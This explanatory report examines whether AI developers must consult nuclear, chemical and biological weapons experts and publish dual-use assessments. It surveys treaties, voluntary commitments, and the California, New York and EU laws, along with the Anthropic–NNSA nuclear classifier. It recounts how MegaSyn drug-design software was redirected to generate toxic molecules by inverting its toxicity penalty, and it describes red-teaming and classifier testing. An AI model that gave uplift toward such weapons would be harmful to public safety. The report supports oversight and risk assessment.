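# AI developers' obligations to consult non-proliferation experts and publish dual-use assessments

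## Dual-use AI and why developers are asked to consult weapons experts

Governments, arms control specialists and some AI developers now expect a developer that is about to release a very capable model to do two things. The first is to consult experts on how nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are made and how states stop them from spreading. The second is to publish a dual-use assessment, which describes how people could misuse the model, how the developer tested for this, what the tests found and what safeguards it added. Depending on the country and the company, each duty may be a moral claim by outsiders, a voluntary promise by the developer, or a legal requirement.

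"Dual-use" describes anything that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Nitroglycerine, for example, lowers blood pressure and is also an explosive. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, of ETH Zurich and Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, give this example in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022). They think most research could be misused in some way. Sam Weiss Evans goes further in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (2022), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. He argues that all research is dual-use, and that security rules wrongly concentrate on lists of known pathogens while new dangers appear in fields that nobody watches.

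If Evans is right, developers can't use the label "dual-use" to decide which models require consulting a weapons expert. A better criterion is uplift, which is how much better someone performs a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available to them. A model that recites a chemistry textbook gives almost no uplift because the textbook is already available, but one that can work out why someone's experiment keeps failing might give a lot.

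Proliferation is the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to states or groups that don't have them. Non-proliferation experts specialize in preventing it, and may work for governments, treaty bodies, laboratories, universities or institutes. The field often adds radiological weapons, such as "dirty bombs", and shortens the list to CBRN. Most of the pressure to consult these experts falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Because these models are general-purpose, the same one that helps a student with homework will also respond to questions about virology, whether or not the company planned for that.

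### The weapons treaties and whom they bind

Three treaties are the main checks on these weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear sites to check that material meant for power stations and research is not used to make bombs.

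The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has 193 member states. Its enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, supervised the destruction of members' declared stockpiles, which was completed in 2023. The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a World Federation of United Nations Associations handbook for student delegates, explains that OPCW inspectors also visit the ordinary chemical industry. They can inspect private companies because the states where those companies operate agreed to it.

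Biology has nothing similar. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has 187 member states, but no organisation implements it. It has a support unit in Geneva with four staff, according to the United Nations' background document on the convention (2024), which the unit prepared. The staff run meetings and handle the annual reports that governments submit on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. Nobody is responsible for checking that the reports are true, and member states are still arguing over whether anyone should be. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington think tank, reports that an August 2026 session ended with five days of negotiating time left to finish recommendations on verification and six other subjects before a treaty review in 2027.

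None of these bodies has any authority over an AI company. The treaties bind states, which must then bind the people and firms inside them through national legislation. The Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, obliges each member to take any measures necessary to prevent the development of biological weapons, and a government could reasonably read that as a reason to regulate AI models. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a public policy researcher at Virginia Tech, writes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering to Them* (2026) that the OPCW wants AI companies to engage with it but has no power to make them hand over their model evaluations or the results of their red-teaming (having people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model to find its weaknesses). Nuclear diplomacy has made less progress. At the 2026 review conference of the nuclear treaty, negotiators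 cut every mention of AI from the draft final document, and then failed to agree on a document at all.

### Why neither side can judge the risk alone

There is no inspector to call on, so the case for consulting weapons experts has to rest on the different knowledge that developers and experts have. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies may be the first to recognise a new capability, but that weapons and conflict experts are needed to judge when it creates a concrete security risk. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) add in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that governments also have a partial view, and criticise the lack of a standing forum where the three groups can share what they know.

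Both articles come from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the California institute whose April 2026 conference at Asilomar led to seven principles on AI and nuclear and biological security. They also share three authors. They therefore represent one group of non-proliferation experts arguing that the world needs to listen to experts like them, which is a reason to discount their argument a little, though its reasoning can still be judged on its merits.

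One reason for asking developers is that they control access to a frontier model before its release, so their staff are the first who can find out what it can do. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit previously unknown security holes in software, a danger no outsider could have identified first.

Whether a model is dangerous depends both on what it can do and on what was stopping attackers before it existed, and very little of the latter is visible from inside an AI company. For nuclear weapons, Shaw and colleagues list the obstacles as fissile material, precision manufacturing, delivery systems, testing, and command and control. A chatbot cannot supply fissile material. For biological weapons, skill and laboratory practice matter more. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* describes building engineered viruses from AI designs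 as "not trivial" but warns that the technological barriers keep dropping.

How much a model helps a weapons project depends heavily on which step it helps with, as a toy calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a project has three independent steps, and a group has a 90% chance of managing step A, an 80% chance at step B and a 1% chance at step C. The group's overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.72%. A model that makes step A certain raises the overall chance only to 0.8%. A second model that doesn't help with A or B but raises step C from 1% to 5% brings the overall chance to 3.6%, five times the original, even though it might do worse than the first on a general science exam.

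A developer can measure how much a model helps with each step of making a weapon. A weapons expert has some idea which steps a particular group can probably already do and where it is stuck. Estimating how much the model would raise the group's overall chance of success requires both. Without the expert, a developer may overreact to a model that recites textbook facts, or may release one that solves the hard step without realizing it. An expert without access to the model can only guess what it can do.

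Shaw and colleagues argue that a developer has much less room for restraint once it has released a capability and people have built it into their work. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the developer has no such room after release because it cannot recall the copies, so any later advice comes too late to change the release.

This reasoning works only if, among other things, a lack of knowledge or skill is one of the obstacles holding an attacker back. A better adviser does little for an attacker who lacks only material, so the argument is weaker for a terrorist group that wants a nuclear bomb than for one that wants a pathogen. Shaw and colleagues largely accept this, but they cite research suggesting that AI could eventually help technically advanced states overcome the bottlenecks in building a nuclear weapon.

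The experts' knowledge of how weapons programmes fail also comes largely from programmes that had no AI, so it may not carry over to new tools. An AI assistant, or a laboratory that runs experiments on remote instructions, might make easier a step that defeated a well-funded state programme decades ago. The OPCW's scientific advisers concluded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals. An expert who is sure that hands-on know-how is the bottleneck should therefore watch people use a model before saying so about that model.

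The argument for consulting weapons experts is weakest where it assumes that developers and experts hold separate knowledge, because a developer can bring both kinds of knowledge into one company by hiring the experts. Sofi reports that Anthropic advertised for someone to manage its policy on chemical weapons and powerful explosives, and asked for five or more years' work in the field. OpenAI reportedly advertised a nearly identical job. Sofi worries that these hires answer to a board and a chief executive in a competitive market, who can overrule or dismiss them. That is a good argument for independent advice, and the argument about separate knowledge can't replace it.

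Hiring experts doesn't fully close the gap. Shaw and colleagues report that few people are qualified and that competition for them is fierce, so not every developer can hire one. New employees also can't bring classified information from their former government jobs.

Herzog and colleagues cite a 2026 safety report which found that several frontier developers had recently added restrictions to their systems because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. This uncertainty may be a sign that the gap exists in practice, since a company that can measure a model's ability may not know how useful that ability would be to an attacker. But the question may simply be hard, in which case weapons experts would not have been able to answer it either.

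### A drug company tests its own software

An early example of dual-use AI comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small private company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that was not a frontier developer. It uses AI software called MegaSyn to propose new drug molecules for rare and communicable diseases. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons, Researchers Warn*, the organisers of an international conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company in 2020 to speak about how someone might misuse software like MegaSyn.

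The conference was Spiez CONVERGENCE, which Spiez Laboratory and ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies have held about every two years since 2014. The organisers pick speakers whose research might affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties, and they bring together start-ups, multinationals, academics and government officials. Sean Ekins, the chief executive of Collaborations, had not been thinking about such risks. He told WRAL TechWire, a local business news site, that for the head of a small firm, "the misuse of technology is the last thing on my mind."

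MegaSyn normally penalizes molecules that it predicts to be toxic. Ekins and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, changed it to reward toxicity instead and left it running overnight on a 2015 Mac. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the nerve agent VX.

Both men felt uneasy about having run the program at all, and they decided to stop there, without narrowing down the list or making or testing anything on it. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought this was right because once they had demonstrated a potential threat, "their obligation was not to push it any further." They presented the work at the conference, briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and in 2022 published a commentary in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence. Two of its four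 authors were weapons specialists, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. The commentary described the danger but left out the operational detail, though the journal's reviewers could see more of the method than its readers could.

The experiment proved less than the headlines suggested. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of AI in cancer drug design, rightly says that the experiment showed how easily somebody can redirect such a system and how many candidate molecules it produces, but not that any particular molecule was toxic, since nobody made one. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, had a broader objection. Past weapons programmes have repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may not work in practice, and she thought that restricting access to such software on this evidence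 could be premature.

The conference organisers were also fairly calm about the result. Brackmann and colleagues called it a wake-up call, but noted that anyone who used the new molecules as weapons would still be breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that an attacker would find long-established agents easier to pursue than an untried design. Invernizzi co-wrote both this calmer assessment and the original warning, so the two do not come from opposing groups.

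In terms of the toy calculation, the company had found that its software was extremely good at one step, and arms control experts told it that this was probably not the step holding attackers back. The company could not have learned that from its list of molecules, and the experts could not have produced the list without the software. This is thin evidence, since it involves one firm with one specialised tool, and nobody has tested the experts' judgement here either. But it does show the two kinds of knowledge being combined, with the experts offering as much reassurance as alarm.

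It should bother people that Collaborations might never have asked whether its work could be misused if the organisers had invited a different toxicity modeller. The scientists had written of misuse, "We are not trained to consider it." Evans points out that the company depended on a lucky invitation, and that such wake-up calls should come at the start of the design process, before there is a product.

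### Consulting and publishing are separate duties

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals worked with outside specialists, who prompted the test and helped write it up, and published an account of the danger. People now ask frontier developers to do both, though a developer can easily do one without the other.

A developer could consult properly by bringing in weapons scientists from a national laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, giving them months with the model, and changing its safeguards on their advice. But if it published nothing, outsiders could not distinguish it from a developer that ignored the advice or never asked for any. Sofi has a similar concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, and finds it unclear whether anyone outside the two companies will ever see the evaluations that their new weapons specialists carry out.

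Publishing an assessment without consulting weapons experts is a harder failure to spot, because it looks like openness. A developer could publish forty pages of test results on biology and chemistry, with every test chosen and graded by its own engineers, and with nobody involved who knows which steps defeat real weapons programmes. The tests might then all cover a step that isn't one of them.

The duties to consult experts and to publish assessments also conflict. Good expert advice tends to contain information hazards, meaning risks that arise from publishing true information. For example, an expert may explain which step is hardest and how the model helps with it, which the developer should not publish. A developer that consults well will therefore have more to withhold than one that consults badly, and its published assessment may well look less detailed. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals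 published its warning and withheld the molecules, which was fairly easy because there was a single experiment and one obvious thing to hide.

Publication also has more legal backing than consultation does. Sofi noted in April 2026 that California's SB-53 and parts of the EU's AI Act already required frontier developers to publish risk-management frameworks, but that neither specifically addressed the weapons evaluations developers were hiring people to run.

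## What principles, company promises and laws require

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a developer to consult a non-proliferation expert before releasing a model. All three have laws that require large developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks to the public, a regulator or both. New York's takes effect in January 2027. The demand for consultation rests mostly on moral claims by arms control specialists and on voluntary promises by companies, which are usually vague about who the outside experts should be.

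| Text | Status | On outside experts | On publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles, June 2026 | Moral claim | Assess capabilities before release; no explicit duty to consult | Nothing |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary promise | Internal and external security testing before release | Public reports on significant new models |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Voluntary promise | Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | A published safety framework |
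| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary promise | An external auditor for the company's controls | Nothing; auditors report to the board |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary government scheme | Government access for up to 30 days, based on hacking ability | Nothing |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Law | Disclose whether third parties took part; using them is optional | Safety framework, plus a risk summary with each new model |
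| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Law | Modelled on California's | Safety framework |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Law, with a voluntary code for complying | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | Full report to the regulator, public summary where necessary |

### The Asilomar Principles

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) held its conference on 8 and 9 April 2026 at Asilomar, California, where geneticists had agreed in 1975 on limits to early gene-splicing experiments. According to the center's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), the roughly 100 participants included people from frontier AI laboratories, several foreign ministries and the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons.

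The conference's five-member secretariat adopted the principles in June, drawing on the discussions. The participants didn't sign them, so a company hasn't committed to them just because its staff attended. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the first statement of a continuing "Asilomar Process" and leaves them open to refinement.

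Under Principle 4, developers have a "special responsibility" to help anticipate nuclear and biological risks. They should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. The assessment should cover whether a capability lowers the practical barriers to getting or using a weapon, and whether it changes anyone's incentives. The part about incentives is unusual because no test of a model can measure it. A government that comes to believe AI will let a rival build a weapon faster may start its own programme, whether or not the model actually helps. Someone who studies how states make these decisions would have to judge that risk.

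Principle 4 does not explicitly require developers to consult non-proliferation experts, and it does not require them to publish their assessments. A developer could satisfy its wording with a secret assessment by its own engineers. The call for outside experts comes from the companion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, where Herzog and colleagues propose a standing forum in which developers and security experts "jointly determine" which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The experts would share in the decision, not just give advice. The article argues for this because companies have often stopped short of restricting their own commercially valuable models.

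The principles also give developers no guidance on chemical weapons, such as nerve agents, because the conference was about nuclear and biological weapons.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made their first collective promises to the Biden White House in July 2023. Their main commitment was to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release" (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2023). The accompanying document named biological, chemical and radiological risks, including ways a system might lower the barriers to developing a weapon. It also committed the companies to publish reports on the capabilities, limits and risks of significant new models.

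The companies' 2023 promise is closer to the two duties than anything in the Asilomar text, but it was voluntary. The companies intended it to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. California now has such a law and the federal government doesn't, so a company could argue either that the promise has expired or that it still applies.

Sixteen companies then signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain. They included the large American developers and firms from China, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework, its own policy on testing for severe risks and acting on the results. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

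Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed only to consider evaluations by independent third parties or governments "as appropriate", which lets each company decide when they are appropriate. They also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Safety frameworks like these normally name the kinds of harm the company will watch for, set a capability threshold for each, and state which safeguards the company will add when a model reaches it. In the version OpenAI published in April 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps people with only basic technical training to make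 known biological or chemical threats. That version put nuclear and radiological risks in a separate group of research topics without such a threshold.

The categories in a company's rules largely determine which experts it consults. A company with a biology threshold needs someone who can judge whether a model has crossed it. If it has no nuclear threshold, its own rules give it no reason to consult a nuclear specialist. Each company writes these rules itself and can change them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

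### The White House accord of September 2026

The newest promise dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft, which signed an earlier promise in 2023, is not among the signatories. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text left open whether to turn its steps into law later.

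Under the accord, each company agreed to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment, and to have both an internal team and an independent external auditor check that the controls work. A board committee will receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the controls must cover biosecurity and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, but that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

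The accord doesn't require auditors to be weapons experts, though a company could hire one who is. According to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company builds a filter that blocks questions about forty listed toxins, an auditor can confirm that it blocks all forty without knowing whether those are the right forty, or whether the real danger lies in help with some laboratory step that mentions no toxin by name. The accord also doesn't list nuclear threats among the areas to monitor, and it contains no promise to publish what the auditors find.

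At a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold the first board committee review by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the same January dates. The order is odd, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have any minimum standards for the auditors to check against.

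### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later refinement of the model, so a company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 4 × 10^25 on improving it is covered, with a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation.

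The duties that concern weapons fall almost entirely on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. A system card (the document that developers already publish with a model) counts as this report if it contains the required information.

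The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One of the three ways a model can do so is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The definition includes something like a test of uplift. It excludes information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of model that the act covers. Reciting a chemistry textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the act, but a developer can't excuse its model because a rival's chatbot already gives the same dangerous answer. The definition also covers only "expert-level" help, so it leaves out weaker help that a beginner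 might still gain a lot from.

SB 53 names the weapons and makes large developers publish how they assess the risk and what they found. Sofi's claim that neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act specifically addressed the weapons evaluations that developers were hiring people to run is therefore too strong for SB 53. Sofi has a better case about the evaluations themselves, because SB 53 doesn't list any test, set a pass mark, or say who is qualified to run one.

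The law is weaker still on outside experts. A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" using third parties to assess risks, and each transparency report must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. On a plain reading, a company could comply by reporting that it used none, or by naming a software testing firm with no knowledge of weapons.

SB 53 can turn a promise to consult experts into a legal duty, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If a framework commits the company to giving outside biosecurity specialists access before each major release, and the company skips that step, it breaks the law. It can delete the commitment, but it must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. But a company that promises less has fewer ways to break the law, so a cautious lawyer might advise against writing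 the commitment down at all.

In July 2025, a California Assembly analysis described a version of the bill that would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law doesn't require them. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. An outside weapons scientist who advises a developer under contract therefore doesn't get the protection that the act gives the company's own risk staff for reporting a danger, though other laws may help.

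Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies only to large developers. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

The act leaves two gaps. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue isn't "large", so it only has to publish basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The act also covers only general-purpose models, which excludes specialised tools such as MegaSyn, the drug-design software that proposed thousands of toxic molecules. A survey of more than 1,100 biological AI models by the research group Epoch AI found that fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse, according to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026).

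SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a national laboratory tests a model under a contract that forbids disclosing the results, the developer might be exempt from the law's requirement to publish a summary of them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that the bill as drafted imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

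Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final version adopts California's definition of covered models, while the original also required training costs above $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue cutoff and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Like California, New York will require large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

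New York's law differs from California's mainly in its reporting deadline and its oversight. Developers will have 72 hours to disclose a safety incident in New York, against 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York is also setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services with the power to write further rules. The office may matter more than the deadline, since it might eventually specify what a credible weapons assessment contains, which neither legislature did.

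The act also covers companies based outside New York. According to Pozza and colleagues, it applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, which should include any major chatbot.

### The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, the most detailed disclosures go to regulators, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) identifies this as the notable difference from California's public reports.

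The EU also sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, whatever the developer's revenue. The developer must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These legal duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

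The EU AI Act's binding articles don't mention weapons, but its preamble lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those the act covers. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign and follow the code can use it to show compliance with the act. Those that don't sign, such as Meta, have to show compliance some other way.

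The code comes closer than any of the American texts to requiring developers to consult weapons experts. It lists CBRN risk as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Besides running their own tests, signatories must bring in independent external evaluators with significant expertise in the kind of risk at issue, which for CBRN ought to mean people who know something about weapons. A developer can skip the outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception could well apply, given the shortage of weapons specialists that Shaw and colleagues describe.

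The code's signatories must give the EU's AI Office a full report on the model by the time they release it. They must publish a summary only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out material that would weaken their safeguards. So Sofi's remark is true of the act's binding articles but not of the code, through which most of the large developers have chosen to comply.

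### Washington's voluntary testing

The United States has no federal equivalent of SB 53, but it has two voluntary schemes under which the government tests models before release.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, told officials to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

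Weapons experts have no part in that decision. A model that was very good at virology but poor at hacking would not count as covered. The mattsbiodefense newsletter called biology "conspicuously" out of scope.

Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Administration officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies about the rules that week, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, and the framework was still secret in September. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or reveal that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's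 chief executive, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model.

The older scheme matters more for chemical and biological weapons. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do, and specialists from across government can take part, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

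Working with the federal AI safety center is probably the best route in the United States for a developer that wants government specialists to probe a model for chemical or biological dangers, and a reasonable way to meet the duty to consult. It does very little to get assessments published. In November the center, which had by then changed its name, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and officials have recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

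### One model released in California and the EU

Suppose an American company with $4 billion in annual revenue has signed the whole EU code. It trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in California and the EU on 1 March 2027. The company's duties on weapons risk would be roughly as follows.

| When | What the company must do | For whom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
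| Within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations | Give notice of the model | European Commission | EU law |
| Before release | Publish a safety framework with its risk thresholds | The public | California law |
| Before release | Assess CBRN risk, with independent external evaluators taking part | AI Office, through the model report | EU code |
| By release day | Hand over the full model report | AI Office | EU code |
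| By release day | Publish a transparency report with its risk assessments, their results and the role of third parties | The public | California law |
| Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Summarise the risks from using its own models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | California law |
| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | Report it | Office of Emergency Services | California law |

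If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California's deadline is 24 hours, and the company must report the incident to a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's 72-hour rule also applies if the model is available there.

Suppose the company hires an outside virologist, who finds that the model is good at solving a laboratory problem that beginners usually can't solve. The AI Office should learn this from the full report. Californians should learn that an outside evaluator took part and see a summary of the assessment's findings. The company may cut the detail from the public version to protect public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the uncut text for five years.

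If the company doesn't hire the virologist or anybody else, its California report can state that no third party took part. Under the EU code, however, the company would have to show that one of the two exceptions applied or prove some other way that it had met the AI Act's requirements. If it did neither, it could be fined up to 3% of its revenue, or $120 million. California could seek at most $1 million for a single violation, or 0.025% of the company's revenue.

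Suppose that a month after releasing a model, a company catches a user trying to get help with a pathogen and closes the account before anyone is hurt. This isn't a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, because the definition requires actual harm in cases involving weapons, so the company doesn't have to tell anyone in the state. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several efforts by scientists to use its Claude model for research that could have led to biological weapons. SB 53 did not require it to report them.

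## Which experts to consult on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Laws and voluntary commitments mostly let each developer choose which experts to consult, and the right experts depend on the type of weapon. Governments hold much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons and keep it secret. The treaty body for chemical weapons has long experience with inspections but little with AI. Biological weapons have no such body, so developers test for that risk with help from a loose collection of companies, non-profits and government teams.

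### Nuclear weapons and the problem of secrecy

Nuclear reactors and bombs rely on the same physics, so a developer can't just stop its model from discussing nuclear physics. It needs to know how to distinguish conversations that suggest someone is working on a weapon from the many it has with students, engineers and hospital staff. The people who know this best work or used to work for nuclear-armed governments, and they can't share the details with outsiders. In the United States, they are mostly at the national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's warheads.

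Writing a private test of weapon design wouldn't solve the problem, because the test itself might become secret. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work under the Atomic Energy Act and made it illegal to distribute. A developer's test and model answers could be classified too, and without security clearance the developer couldn't find out whether the answers were right.

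Anthropic consulted the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) through a voluntary partnership that began in April 2024. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. NNSA then gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the contents. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

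Testing the classifier was also awkward because NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic wouldn't share its users' conversations, so they used invented ones. Anthropic generated test prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) from examples NNSA supplied, and NNSA checked the classifier's labels. In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

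The absence of false alarms is limited evidence because the test included few harmless prompts. The two percentages imply that about 73% of the 300 prompts were harmful. The classifier therefore saw about 220 harmful prompts, of which it missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have a 9% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear matters is harmless, and a 3% error rate on 10,000 of their conversations would produce 300 false alarms, enough to make a handful of real cases hard to find.

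*Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 2025) reported that Anthropic was already running the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic when it announced the project in August 2025. The classifier wrongly flagged people discussing news from the Middle East, and Anthropic needed a second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, to identify them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is a fairer test than the invented prompts, but Anthropic gives no numbers for it.

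The test prompts came from NNSA's own examples, so a good score shows that the classifier learned what NNSA described, but not whether NNSA's list is complete. Outsiders can't inspect the list. Anthropic's account also contains no findings from the year of red-teaming, so the public knows that a safeguard exists but not how much Claude could have helped a bomb-maker without it.

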